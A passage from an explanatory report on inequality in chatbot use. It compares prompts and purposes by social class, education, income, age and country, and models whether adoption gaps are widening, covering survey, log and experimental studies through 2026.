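The researchers also asked respondents for the last ten questions or requests they had sent to a chatbot, and collected 6,482 of these prompts:

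| | Lower class | Middle class | Upper class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 27.0 words | 22.3 words | 18.4 words |
| Average concreteness of words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting or similar phrase | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with a question word such as "how" | 46.6% | 43.5% | 45.4% |

Upper-class users wrote prompts about a third shorter than those of lower-class users, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how concrete the prompts were was also statistically significant, but tiny. The paper's summary says that lower-class users more often write "hello" and "thank you" to chatbots, but the differences in the use of such phrases were not statistically significant.

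A simple program that guessed the writer's social class from the words in a prompt scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. This suggests that prompts from different classes differ detectably but overlap a great deal.

The clearest contrasts are in what people needed. A lower-class respondent asked for the best way to reduce debt, while an upper-class respondent asked how long to invest. For help with jobs, one wanted a covering letter for a restaurant and another wanted strategies for managing a team. These are selected examples, but they suggest many differences in use come from differences in people's lives, which better prompting would not change.

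A shorter prompt is not necessarily better, since a longer one may give a chatbot details it needs, such as the user's income and monthly bills. Bassignana and colleagues speculate that upper-class users write shorter prompts because their wider vocabularies let them use fewer words, but they found no significant difference in the variety of words used. They did not compare the quality of the answers, so their study shows differences in style and purpose, not in skill.

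The comparisons also don't adjust for age or education. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have had a chatbot invent their ten prompts instead of copying real ones.

### Work and private use in ChatGPT's logs

Platform logs record real prompts rather than invented ones. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted messages from personal ChatGPT accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, using an automated system that protected users' privacy. Many of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to the messages. They also matched a set of users to information about their education and occupation.

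In results quoted in the economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree were about paid work, compared with 46% for those with a bachelor's degree and 48% for those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics cut the differences roughly in half, which would leave 5 or 6 percentage points between the most and least educated groups. The range by occupation was wider, from 40% in non-professional jobs to 57% in computing.

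These shares probably understate the education gap in work use. They cover only personal accounts, and graduates may be more likely to have an account provided by their employer. The shares also don't measure how much people use ChatGPT. If a graduate sends 100 messages a month and a non-graduate sends 50, shares of 48% and 37% mean that the graduate sends 48 work messages and the non-graduate about 18.

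Users in well-paid professional jobs were more likely to ask ChatGPT for information or advice and less likely to have it carry out a task, such as drafting text. Asking accounted for 47% of work messages in computing jobs and 32% in non-professional jobs. Chatterji and colleagues think advice is especially valuable in jobs that depend on good decisions. But a carer who could not write a clear letter to the council herself may gain more from having ChatGPT write it than a manager gains from a second opinion.

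AI help with writing could reduce inequality if the people who find writing hardest use it most. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* reports that most Americans who write with AI are not among the least confident writers, but that could be simply because few people lack confidence. To tell whether AI is helping weaker writers catch up, we would need to know what share of people at each confidence level use it. The share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% over about a year to 2026.

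### Purposes in richer and poorer countries

Daepp and Slaughter used logs from Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot to compare what people used it for across 227 countries and territories. They sampled up to 250 users per country from April to September 2024, or 54,841 users and 686,722 conversations in all. They left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so the results describe repeat users.

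An AI model sorted each conversation into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure. Its labels matched those of one of two human reviewers 74% of the time, more often than the reviewers agreed with each other (70%).

In two-thirds of countries, most people who used Copilot used it mainly for schooling. The share who did so was higher in poorer countries, and its correlation with national income per person was −0.64. Paid work was also a more common main purpose in poorer countries, but the correlation was weaker (−0.38). Leisure (0.69) and household tasks (0.76) were more common in richer countries, though few people used Copilot mainly for household tasks.

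This is the opposite of what Bassignana and colleagues found among individuals, where the lower class used chatbots more for entertainment. Both results can be right, because patterns between countries, like those between counties, need not hold between individuals. The people who used Copilot in a poor country in 2024 may have been mostly students from well-off families. Suppose that students everywhere devote 70% of their conversations to schooling and other users devote 10%. If students make up 70% of users in a poor country and 30% in a rich one, the shares for schooling are:

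Poor country: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10% = 52%

Rich country: 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 10% = 28%

The gap is 24 points even though students behave the same way in both countries, and so do other users. The log data can't show whether this explains the actual pattern, because they don't include users' incomes or occupations.

The pattern may also have changed since 2024. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that use among people over 35 is rising in nearly every country. As more people who left school long ago start using chatbots, the share of conversations about schooling should fall.

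Language also affects what people within a country get from a chatbot. Copilot users relied heavily on English where the models handled the local language badly. In the Italian survey, 56.5% of graduate users sometimes wrote to chatbots in English, compared with 38.2% of non-graduates. Some respondents said English produced more reliable answers. A smaller group used only Italian because they knew no other language well enough. If English gets better results, graduates have an advantage even over non-graduates on the same free plan.

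### The argument that educated people check more

Daepp and Slaughter's logs and the Italian survey show what people ask for, but how much people benefit also depends on what they do with the answers. Morisco argues that educated people will check the answers more, starting from a difference between chatbots and search engines. A person using a search engine chooses between sources, but a chatbot writes an answer that often can't be traced to a particular source, so the user has to judge whether it is plausible.

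Morisco has no data on whether people with more education do this better, and acknowledges that knowledge of the subject or digital skill may matter independently of education. For example, an electrician without a degree is better able than a historian with a doctorate to notice a dangerous answer about wiring.

The size of the resulting gap would depend on how often chatbots are wrong and how much harm the errors do. A simple model of the average benefit per answer is:

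benefit = (1 − e) × g − e × (1 − c) × h

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers the user catches, g is the gain from a correct answer and h is the harm from acting on a wrong one. The difference in benefit between two groups that differ only in how many errors they catch is:

e × h × (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a correct one does good, and one group catches 80% of errors while the other catches 40%. If 10% of answers are wrong, the groups' average benefits per answer are 0.8 and 0.6 times the gain from a correct answer. If only 2% are wrong, they are 0.96 and 0.92. The gap shrinks as chatbots become more accurate, unless people start using them for more serious matters, which would raise the harm from a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one.

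Savoldi and colleagues report differences by age, not education. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that chatbot users aged 65 and over used chatbots more for finding information. These older users rated their own ability to recognise errors at −0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.54 for users under 35. These self-ratings may reflect modesty as much as skill.

To test directly how well people check chatbot answers, researchers could give the same answers, some with planted errors, to people with different levels of education and let them look things up. They could then see who checked, who caught the errors and whether knowledge of the subject mattered more than schooling.

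### An experiment with students

No such test has settled the question, but an experiment has examined the broader claim that AI helps people with stronger academic backgrounds more. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, to teach themselves about large language models for at least three hours a day for three days.

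The students first took a 15-question test, and those with fewer than eight correct answers counted as novices. Anand and Idan then randomly assigned students either to use only the free version of ChatGPT or to use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except a language model. Some novices in the ChatGPT group were randomly chosen to get extra help. At the end, everyone took a 28-question test, and the top 10% earned a $150 bonus.

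| Group | Average score (out of 1) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Other resources | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Novices with ChatGPT alone | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Novices with ChatGPT and a roadmap of topics | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Novices with ChatGPT and an extra hour a day | 0.37 | 0.22 |

The ChatGPT group scored 0.08 higher, a difference that remained statistically significant after adjustment for earlier test scores and grades. The benefit did not differ significantly between students with high and low grade point averages (p = 0.59), or between those with more and less prior knowledge of the subject (p = 0.2).

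Students gained more from ChatGPT if they had more of what Anand and Idan call AI interaction competence, the ability to write clear prompts, check and filter the answers, and refine them over several exchanges. Novices gained the most if they had this skill, but much less if they didn't.

The results on grades and earlier knowledge are weaker than they look, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference. Suppose that 150 students finished, half in each condition, and that scores had a standard deviation of 0.245. For a student whose grades were one standard deviation above average, the margin of error for any extra benefit from ChatGPT would be about:

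1.96 × 0.245 × √(1/75 + 1/75) = 0.08

That is as large as the average benefit. Students with high grades could have gained 50% more than the average student without the experiment detecting it, though adjusting for earlier scores would make somewhat smaller differences detectable.

An exploratory analysis hints that ChatGPT could reduce how much students who start with less knowledge catch up. Among students without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start improved most, while gains in the ChatGPT group were more even. Students with very little knowledge did not seem to do better with ChatGPT than with other resources, perhaps because they didn't know what to ask.

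The result for AI skill is also uncertain. Anand and Idan first list this skill among the things students rated about themselves beforehand, but later say they inferred it from students' behaviour rather than from self-ratings. If students did rate themselves, the ratings may have measured confidence rather than skill. The students were also learning how language models work, which may be easier for people who are good at using them. The same students might have had no such advantage in accounting or law.

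Dropout could also have distorted the scores. Twenty students left the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine in the other group. If the weaker students left, that group's average would be too high and the benefit of ChatGPT would look too small, whereas losing the stronger students would make the benefit look too large.

The experiment supports only part of Morisco's argument. Checking answers is one component of the skill Anand and Idan describe, and they did not separate it from writing good prompts. Participants with better grades had no detectable advantage, but all participants were at university, so there was no comparison between people with and without higher education.

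Students given a roadmap of topics scored higher on average, and those with weak AI skills seemed to benefit most, though both results were significant only at the 90% level. Scores also varied less among novices who had the roadmap. An extra hour of study a day made no difference, which suggests that practice without guidance may not be enough, at least over three days.

Anand and Idan did not compare students by family income, so their work does not show whether a gap in AI skill would add to existing inequalities. That depends on who acquires the skill. If people learn it mainly in office jobs where employers encourage them to experiment, it will vary with occupation and pay. If young people with free accounts learn it equally well whatever their parents earn, it could give some of them an advantage that does not depend on family income.

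## Teenagers, parents and schools

Teenagers rarely have a salary or occupation, so researchers group them by their parents' income. In American surveys, teenagers from richer households are more likely to use chatbots, but those from poorer households are more likely to do most of their schoolwork with one.

### How parents might pass the gap on

RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed about 1,000 parents and 1,800 people aged 12 to 18 about how their AI use and attitudes changed from 2025 to 2026. The parents described their own use and what they tell their children about using AI for schoolwork, and the teenagers described how they understood that guidance. Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, reports that use is rising fast in both generations. Higher-income parents use AI more than lower-income parents and encourage their teenagers to use it more, and the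 divide is widening. CRPE, an education research centre, describes a spring 2025 University of Southern California survey that also found that students from higher-income families used AI more.

Diliberti writes in one place that parents' habits and encouragement "are contributing" to the income gap in teenagers' use of AI for school, and in another that they "could contribute" to it. The survey supports only the more cautious wording. Parents probably do make a difference, since an accountant who uses a chatbot at work can show her son how to make it quiz him before a biology test, while a bus driver may never have had a reason to open one.

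*Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?* (Prothero, 2026) suggests that teenagers are absorbing what their parents tell them about AI. But parents and teenagers would also agree if the parents had come to accept what their children were already doing. Children can also influence their parents, as when a girl who uses ChatGPT for chemistry gets her father interested in it. Higher-income families also differ in their children's schools, computers and friends, any of which could raise AI use even if the parents never mentioned it.

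Following the same families for a year would help separate these explanations. If parents' encouragement matters, teenagers whose parents encouraged AI use in 2025 should have increased their use more by 2026 than similar teenagers whose parents did not. However, a school that promoted AI to both parents and teenagers could produce the same result. Researchers could test the effect more rigorously by giving a random half of parents advice on using AI with their children, then comparing the two groups of teenagers.

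Even if parents' encouragement has a real effect, it might explain only part of the gap. As with encouragement from employers, how much it explains depends on how much more common it is among higher-income parents.

### Any use and heavy reliance

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, conducted in September and October 2025. Of all the teenagers, including those who don't use chatbots for schoolwork, 10% said they did all or most of their schoolwork with help from chatbots. The share was 20% in households with incomes under $30,000 and 7% in those with incomes of $75,000 or more.

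An earlier report on the same survey, by the Pew Research Center (2025), shows the opposite pattern for any use of chatbots, which rose with income from 56% to 66%. Combining the two measures divides teenagers into three groups:

| Household income | Do not use chatbots | Use chatbots, but not for most schoolwork | Do all or most schoolwork with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
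| $30,000 to $74,999 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| $75,000 or more | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Teenagers from the poorest households are more likely than those from the richest to avoid chatbots altogether, but also more likely to rely on them for nearly everything. Moderate use is most common among the richest. Among teenagers who use chatbots, 36% of the poorest group and 11% of the richest do most of their schoolwork with one.

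The gap in heavy reliance is more certain than the gap in any use. The poorest group contained only 300 teenagers, and Pew's margins of error imply that the 13-point gap in heavy reliance could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 20 points. The 10-point gap in any use could be as small as 1 point.

RAND's finding on encouragement is compatible with both patterns, because a parent may recommend a chatbot for checking an essay but not for all homework. Parents may also allow chatbot use without encouraging it. In the Pew survey, 59% of parents in both the poorest and the richest households were comfortable with their teenager using chatbots for help with schoolwork, so heavy reliance among poorer teenagers doesn't seem to come from more permissive parents.

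Part of the income gap in heavy reliance on chatbots overlaps with a gap between ethnic groups. Among Black teenagers, 18% did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots, compared with 16% of Hispanic teenagers and 6% of white teenagers. If 65% of the poorest group and 30% of the richest group were Black or Hispanic, and income made no difference within any ethnic group, the income gap would be about 4 points instead of the actual 13. Under those assumptions, ethnicity accounts for less than a third of the gap.

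The amount of homework also matters, because the question measures the share of it that teenagers do with AI. A boy who has two hours of homework a week and uses a chatbot for three-quarters of it spends an hour and a half with the chatbot. A girl who has ten hours and uses one for a third of it spends more than three hours, but only the boy counts as a heavy user. If schools in poorer areas set less homework, the answers will overstate the difference in how much time teenagers spend with AI.

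Teenagers' choice of chatbot also differs by household income. ChatGPT is more popular among teenagers in households with incomes of $75,000 or more (62%) than in those with less (52%). Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters, is more popular in the lower-income households (14% against 7%). Lower-income parents were also more comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot (30% of those with incomes under $30,000, compared with 18% of those with $75,000 or more).

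### A tutor or a substitute for learning

Students who rely heavily on a chatbot may be using it as a substitute for a tutor their family could not afford. A girl whose parents left school early, for example, can ask it at eleven at night to explain photosynthesis again in simpler terms. But the chatbot may instead be doing her homework, in which case she learns nothing from it. Pew's question does not separate these uses, since both count as doing schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

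The follow-up questions add only a little detail about how teenagers used chatbots for schoolwork. Of those who did, 89% had used them to research a topic, 79% to solve a maths problem and 64% to edit their own writing. The maths figure doesn't separate teenagers who followed every step of a solution from those who copied the last line.

Users' satisfaction is weak evidence for the tutoring interpretation. Black and Hispanic teenagers, who rely on chatbots most, are also more likely than white teenagers to call them extremely or very helpful (38% and 32%, against 22%). But the question was about how helpful chatbots are for completing schoolwork, so teenagers who have a chatbot write the whole essay could also rate it highly.

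Students increasingly worry about AI's effect on learning. In a RAND survey of 1,214 middle school, high school and college students in December 2025, 62% used AI for homework, up from 48% in May, according to MeriTalk SLG. eSchool News (2026) reports that 67% thought using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up from 54% earlier in the year. The figure was 78% among students who don't use AI and 60% among those who do. These are opinions about students in general, so they don't show whether anybody learned less or whether poorer students are at greater risk.

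Experiments give better evidence that AI can cause harm. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, cite three studies suggesting that unguided use of AI can undermine learning. In one, Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some students a chatbot tutor and others a version with guardrails meant to discourage them from letting it do the work. Campos and Singleton conclude that the guardrails changed the tutor's effect by changing how students used it. Guidance also seemed to help the Texas A&M novices who received a roadmap of topics.

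The effect of heavy reliance on chatbots on poorer teenagers probably depends on the guidance they get, and they seem to get less of it at home. Of parents with incomes under $30,000, 43% had ever talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 56% of those with incomes of $75,000 or more. This gap makes harm more plausible for the poorest group, but it is weak evidence about guidance because a conversation about chatbots might be only a warning not to cheat.

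To decide between the two interpretations, researchers would need to know which teenagers have a tutor or a parent who can help, and how they do in exams without AI. If chatbots are replacing tutors, heavy reliance should be most common among teenagers with no other help, and their exam results should hold up. If chatbots are replacing learning, homework marks should rise while exam marks stay the same or fall.

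### Richer and poorer schools

Schools could make up for a lack of AI guidance at home, but those with poorer students have been slower to provide it. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty school districts had trained teachers in AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty districts, according to RAND figures in Brief AI's *College Board* (2026). In an earlier RAND survey that K-12 Dive describes, 25% of principals at low-poverty schools said they had received guidance on AI use, compared with 13% at high-poverty schools. Teachers and principals at high-poverty schools were also less likely to use AI.

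Campos and Singleton asked about more kinds of support in a survey of 1,254 American principals between December 2025 and February 2026. The principals reported that teachers were using AI in 90% of schools by June 2025, but that only 64% of schools had given staff any training in it. Of the schools, 58% had no written policy on generative AI and 76% had no licence or contract for AI tutoring. Nearly half of principals encouraged students to use AI within rules, and almost as many discouraged it without banning it.

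The economists combined seven measures, including written policies, teacher training and AI tutoring, into an index of how far each school had integrated AI. A school one standard deviation more disadvantaged than average scored 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations lower on the index. The pattern held whether they measured disadvantage by subsidised lunches, test scores or neighbourhood income.

This difference is small. If scores follow a bell curve, it would move a school from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That seems unlikely to explain a nearly threefold difference in heavy reliance on chatbots. The gap in teacher training in 2024 looks much larger, partly because RAND compared a group of low-poverty districts with a group of high-poverty ones. Some poorer districts may also have caught up since.

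The gap between types of school is wider and does not follow family income. Private schools scored about 0.39 standard deviations below traditional public schools after adjustment for other characteristics, and charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, scored 0.33 below. A teenager at a private school may therefore have well-off parents who encourage AI use but attend a school with no policy on it.

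District size accounts for about a third of the gap between richer and poorer public schools. A large district can write one policy and train teachers for fifty schools, while a district with two schools must do the same work for far fewer students. Principals' belief that AI improves learning was the strongest predictor of a high score, according to Chicago Booth Review's *AI Inequity Is Developing in Schools*. But it did not account for the gap, perhaps because the belief is about equally common in richer and poorer schools.

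The survey's main weakness is that its final sample includes fewer than 2% of the roughly 70,000 principals invited. To check whether this distorted the results, Campos and Singleton randomly varied the guaranteed payment for taking part. Payments raised the response rate by between 35% and 47%, and adding these more reluctant principals barely changed the gaps between schools. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out that the vast majority, who declined even when offered money, differ from those who took part.

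### Asking parents or asking teenagers

Surveys often ask adults about their children because this is cheaper and doesn't require permission to interview a minor. But parents' answers about chatbots differ from teenagers' own: in the Pew survey, 64% of teenagers said they use chatbots, while only 51% of parents said their teenager does.

Parents' uncertainty could explain the whole 13-point difference between teenagers' and parents' answers, though Fortune (2026) suggested that some teenagers are shielding their use from their parents. 28% of parents said they were not sure whether their teenager used chatbots. If just under half of those parents' teenagers did, the difference would appear even if no parent was wrong and no teenager was hiding anything.

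Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots can depend more on how researchers treat unsure parents than on whether they ask parents or teenagers. If researchers count "not sure" as no, the rate is 51%. If they exclude the unsure parents and the few who have never heard of chatbots, it is 51 out of 69, or 74%, which is higher than the rate teenagers themselves report.

Parents and teenagers report similar income gaps in teenagers' chatbot use. Among parents, 42% in the poorest households and 54% in the richest said their teenager uses chatbots, a gap of 12 points, compared with 10 points in the teenagers' own answers. Parents in both groups underestimate use by a similar amount, so their answers are unreliable for estimating how many teenagers use chatbots but may be usable for measuring the income gap.

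Surveys of parents sometimes include other adults. The newsletter psychoftech reports on a University of Southern California survey from November 2025 in which about a third of the adults described as "parents" were grandparents or others. If grandparents head a larger share of poorer households than of richer ones, some of the apparent effect of income will be an effect of the adults' age. The survey also included 348 teenagers from these households, too few to detect an income gap in teenagers' own AI use much smaller than 10 percentage points.

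Surveys that interview teenagers directly miss some of them, because parents decide whether researchers may contact their children. In the Pew survey, 449 of the 2,067 eligible parents did not consent. If only 50% of their teenagers use chatbots, perhaps because these parents are stricter, including those teenagers would have lowered the overall rate from 64% to about 61%. The effect on the income gap would depend on whether richer or poorer parents refused more often.

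## Whether the gaps are widening or narrowing

Between February 2024 and early 2025, the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 37% to 52% among people with a postgraduate degree, and from 12% to 18% among people with a high-school education or less, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ use of ChatGPT is ticking up* (2024) and *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025). The gap widened from 25 to 34 percentage points, but the ratio fell slightly, from 3.1 to 2.9. Both measures change as a technology spreads, even if one group follows the other with a constant delay. The log-odds gap stays the same in that case.

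### Three measures on one curve

Suppose that two income groups follow the same S-shaped curve and the lower-income group runs L years late. If t0 is the year in which half of the higher-income group uses AI, and k is the steepness of the curve, the shares using AI are:

Higher-income group: p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Lower-income group: p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t0 − L)))

The odds of using AI are the number of users for each non-user, p/(1 − p). At 66% the odds are 66/34, or 1.9, and at 41% they are 41/59, or 0.7. On the higher-income group's curve, the natural logarithm of the odds is:

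ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(t − t0)

This is a straight line that rises by k every year. The lower-income group has a parallel line, k(t − t0 − L). Subtracting the second from the first gives the log-odds gap:

k(t − t0) − k(t − t0 − L) = kL

The date t has dropped out, so the log-odds gap is the same at every stage. The ratio starts close to e^(kL), when hardly anyone uses AI, and falls steadily towards 1. The percentage-point gap starts near zero and peaks when one group is as far above 50% as the other is below it. At the peak it equals:

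1/(1 + e^(−kL/2)) − 1/(1 + e^(kL/2)) = tanh(kL/4)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function found on most scientific calculators.

The 2026 rates of chatbot use reported by Gottfried and colleagues, 66% for upper-income adults and 41% for lower-income adults, give a log-odds gap of 1.03. If that gap never changed, surveys at an earlier and a later stage would find the following (ratios calculated before rounding):

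| Stage | Upper income | Lower income | Point gap | Ratio of users | Ratio of non-users | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 20% | 8% | 12 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 2026 | 66% | 41% | 25 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| Later | 90% | 76% | 14 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.03 |

Between the first two rows, the gap doubles but the ratio falls by a third, so whether inequality appears to widen or narrow depends on the measure. The ratio rises if non-users are compared instead. By the last row, lower-income adults are 2.4 times as likely as upper-income adults to be non-users, up from 1.1 times.

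The 25-point gap in 2026 is about the largest this curve allows, since tanh(1.03/4) is 0.25. If the assumptions hold, the gap should shrink from here.

How fast use is growing gives a rough idea of the delay in years. In the RPS, the share of adults aged 18 to 64 using generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*), or by 0.40 a year in log-odds. Pew's figures for ChatGPT, 18% in July 2023 and 34% in early 2025, imply a rise of about 0.5 a year. Dividing the log-odds gap of 1.03 by these rates gives a delay of 2.1 to 2.6 years. The true delay would be slightly shorter, because a population that mixes early and late groups has a flatter adoption curve than either group alone.

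### A delay or a lower ceiling

The calculation assumes that everyone will eventually use AI. Suppose instead that the two groups start at the same time, but use in the lower-income group can never exceed 62%. Both models fit the rates of 2026:

| Upper income | Lower income, with a delay | Lower income, with a ceiling of 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 12% |
| 66% | 41% | 41% |
| 90% | 76% | 56% |

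With a ceiling, the point gap grows from 8 to 25 to 34, the ratio stays at 1.6, and the log-odds gap rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 2.0. A rising log-odds gap therefore suggests that the groups differ by more than a delay. It does not prove there is a ceiling, because the log-odds gap also rises if use grows more slowly in one group.

Early figures cannot show which of the two models is right. While use is far below a ceiling c, the curve is almost identical to one without a ceiling that is delayed by ln(1/c)/k years, where k is the speed of adoption. For a ceiling of 62% and a speed of 0.45 a year, the delay is about one year.

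The internet provides an example of each outcome. Among Americans with household incomes under $30,000, internet use has become nearly universal, but home broadband was no more common in 2026 than in 2021.

A weakness of the log-odds gap is that small differences in rates near 0% or 100% change it a lot. Internet use is 99% in households with incomes of $100,000 or more and 91% in those with incomes under $30,000. That is a log-odds gap of 2.3, more than twice the gap for chatbots. If the 99% is rounded, the gap could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.0. When rates are this high, the percentage-point gap, which is 8 here, is a better guide to how many people are missing out.

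### A four-year series by age

Age shows how the three measures behave in practice, because Pew has published ChatGPT use by age for four years in a row. The rates come from Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026):

| Year | Ages 18 to 29 | Ages 65 and over | Point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33% | 4% | 29 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| 2024 | 43% | 6% | 37 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
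| 2025 | 58% | 10% | 48 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| 2026 (new wording) | 61% | 19% | 42 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

From 2023 to 2025, the gap between younger and older people grew by 19 percentage points and the ratio fell by almost a third, but the log-odds gap barely changed. The match with the delay model is partly luck, because a figure rounded to 4% could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%. Still, older people seem to have followed much the same curve as younger people, but later.

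In 2026 older people caught up on all three measures. Some of this may come from the change in wording from "ever used" to "ever use", which would lower young people's rate more if more of them had tried ChatGPT and stopped using it. Young people's use may also be approaching its upper limit.

### Compared with the internet

Surveys of AI use cover only a few years, but we can compare AI's education gap with the internet's to judge whether it is large by historical standards. Watanabe matched each European country's use of generative AI in 2025 with its use of the internet in the year when overall use was most similar, accepting only matches within 5 percentage points. This avoids comparing the two technologies at different stages of adoption.

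In 2025, for example, 37.9% of Spaniards had used generative AI in the previous three months. Internet use in Spain was closest to that level in 2003, when 36.6% had been online in the previous three months.

| Spain | High education | Low education | Point gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 2003 | 71.2% | 14.9% | 56 | 2.6 |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 50.6% | 20.2% | 30 | 1.4 |

In the 16 of 35 countries that Watanabe could match, the median education gap was 28.6 points for AI, whereas it had been 56.4 points for internet use. Both the point gap and the log-odds gap were smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries. In the exception, North Macedonia, the point gap was almost the same for both technologies. The median ratio between education groups was 2.8 for AI and 3.9 for the internet.

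The education gap is smaller for AI than it was for the internet at the matched date, mainly because highly educated people used AI less than they had used the internet. Their use was lower in all 16 countries, by a median of 18.5 points. People with little education used AI more than they had used the internet in 12 of the 16 countries, but the median difference across all 16 was only 5 points.

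Overall use could still be similar because Europe now has more graduates. If 15% of a country's people had degrees in 2005, and 75% of graduates and 28% of others were online, then 35% of the whole population was online. If 35% of people had degrees, the same rates would give 44%. In this example, 44% overall use of AI today is equivalent to 35% for the internet in 2005, so matching the two technologies by overall use picks too late a year for the internet.

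Two of Watanabe's checks deal with this problem. One matches countries on the rate among people with medium education, and the other adjusts the internet years to today's mix of education. They cut the median difference between the two technologies from 27.6 points to 10 and 11.5 points, respectively. However, much of that reduction comes from which countries could still be matched. The second check covers seven countries, and in the six that were also in the main comparison, the median difference was only about 16 points before any adjustment.

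The result for ratios is fragile. When Watanabe removed the five countries matched to their first year of internet data, the ratio was smaller for AI than for the internet in 9 of the remaining 11, which chance could explain (p = 0.065). Ratios also become unstable when one rate is very low, as in Romania in 2006, when only 1.7% of people with low education were online.

Students in the low-education group do not explain AI's smaller point gap. Among people aged 25 to 54, the gap was smaller for AI in all 12 countries that could be matched, by a median of 21.7 points. Among people aged 55 to 74, it was smaller in all 18, by a median of 19.9 points. Newer technologies also do not necessarily have smaller gaps. Internet banking spread after the internet but had a larger education ratio in 12 of 15 countries.

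A more serious problem is that the comparison leaves out 12 EU members, including Germany, France, Italy and Sweden, because their internet use was already too high in the first year of usable data. The comparison therefore describes countries where the internet spread relatively late, and can't be extended to the EU as a whole.

Watanabe also did not register the analysis plan publicly. Watanabe says the plan was filed only about six minutes before the first draft of the results, after seeing some of the figures and expecting a smaller gap for AI. This matters less than usual because the data and code are public and the point gap stays smaller in every check, though how much smaller is much less certain.

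### Compared with the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared technologies by time since launch. They counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI, the release of the IBM PC in August 1981 for personal computers, and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995. After two years, 39.5% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Internet use had reached 20% after two years, and PC use was 20% after three years, the earliest point with PC data.

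The later version of the paper concludes that generative AI and PCs had "very similar early work adoption patterns by education, occupation, and other characteristics" (Bick, Blandin and Deming). This comparison suggests that AI is spreading about as unequally as PCs did, while the other suggests that it is spreading more equally than an earlier technology.

Comparing technologies at the same time since launch can mislead when one spreads faster, because the faster one will have reached a higher level of use. This is a problem for overall use, where AI was far ahead. It is a smaller problem for use at work, where generative AI and the PC spread at about the same speed, so comparing them at the same age also means comparing them at roughly the same level of use.

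Both findings can be right. Watanabe's figures cover Europeans aged 16 to 74, including students, pensioners and the unemployed, while the PC comparison covers American workers. A free chatbot on a phone makes it much cheaper to start at home. At work, AI use still depends on whether the job involves writing and analysis, as PC use did. This would produce a smaller education gap in the whole population and a gap like the PC's among workers, though neither study tests the explanation.

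In 2024, men were 9 percentage points more likely than women to use generative AI at work, whereas women had been more likely than men to use PCs at work. Bick and his co-authors suggest that more women used PCs because so many secretaries moved from typewriters to word processors.

### Repeated surveys by education and income

Measuring a trend directly requires asking the same question of the same groups at least twice, and few surveys of AI have published results that allow this. The RPS has measured use every quarter since 2024 and records education and income, but its public series break use down by industry and occupation (St. Louis Fed's *FRED Adds Data About the Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Rainie and Anderson report that use grew in "all demographic groups" between early 2025 and May 2026, but this is consistent with either widening or narrowing gaps, and the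 two surveys may have used different recall periods. Eurostat first asked individuals about generative AI in 2025.

Pew has the most useful figures. In the table, "high school" means a high-school education or less.

| Measure | Groups compared | Rates | Point gap | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025 | Postgraduate and high school | 37% and 12%, then 52% and 18% | 25 → 34 | 3.1 → 2.9 | 1.5 → 1.6 |
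| Ever used ChatGPT, 2024 to 2025 | Bachelor's degree and high school | 29% and 12%, then 51% and 18% | 17 → 33 | 2.4 → 2.8 | 1.1 → 1.6 |
| Used ChatGPT for work, 2024 to 2025 | Postgraduate and high school | 33% and 8%, then 45% and 17% | 25 → 28 | 4.1 → 2.6 | 1.7 → 1.4 |
| Used ChatGPT for work, 2024 to 2025 | Bachelor's degree and high school | 25% and 8%, then 36% and 17% | 17 → 19 | 3.1 → 2.1 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
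| Do at least some work with AI, October 2024 to September 2025 | Bachelor's degree or more and some college or less | 20% and 13%, then 28% and 16% | 7 → 12 | 1.5 → 1.8 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
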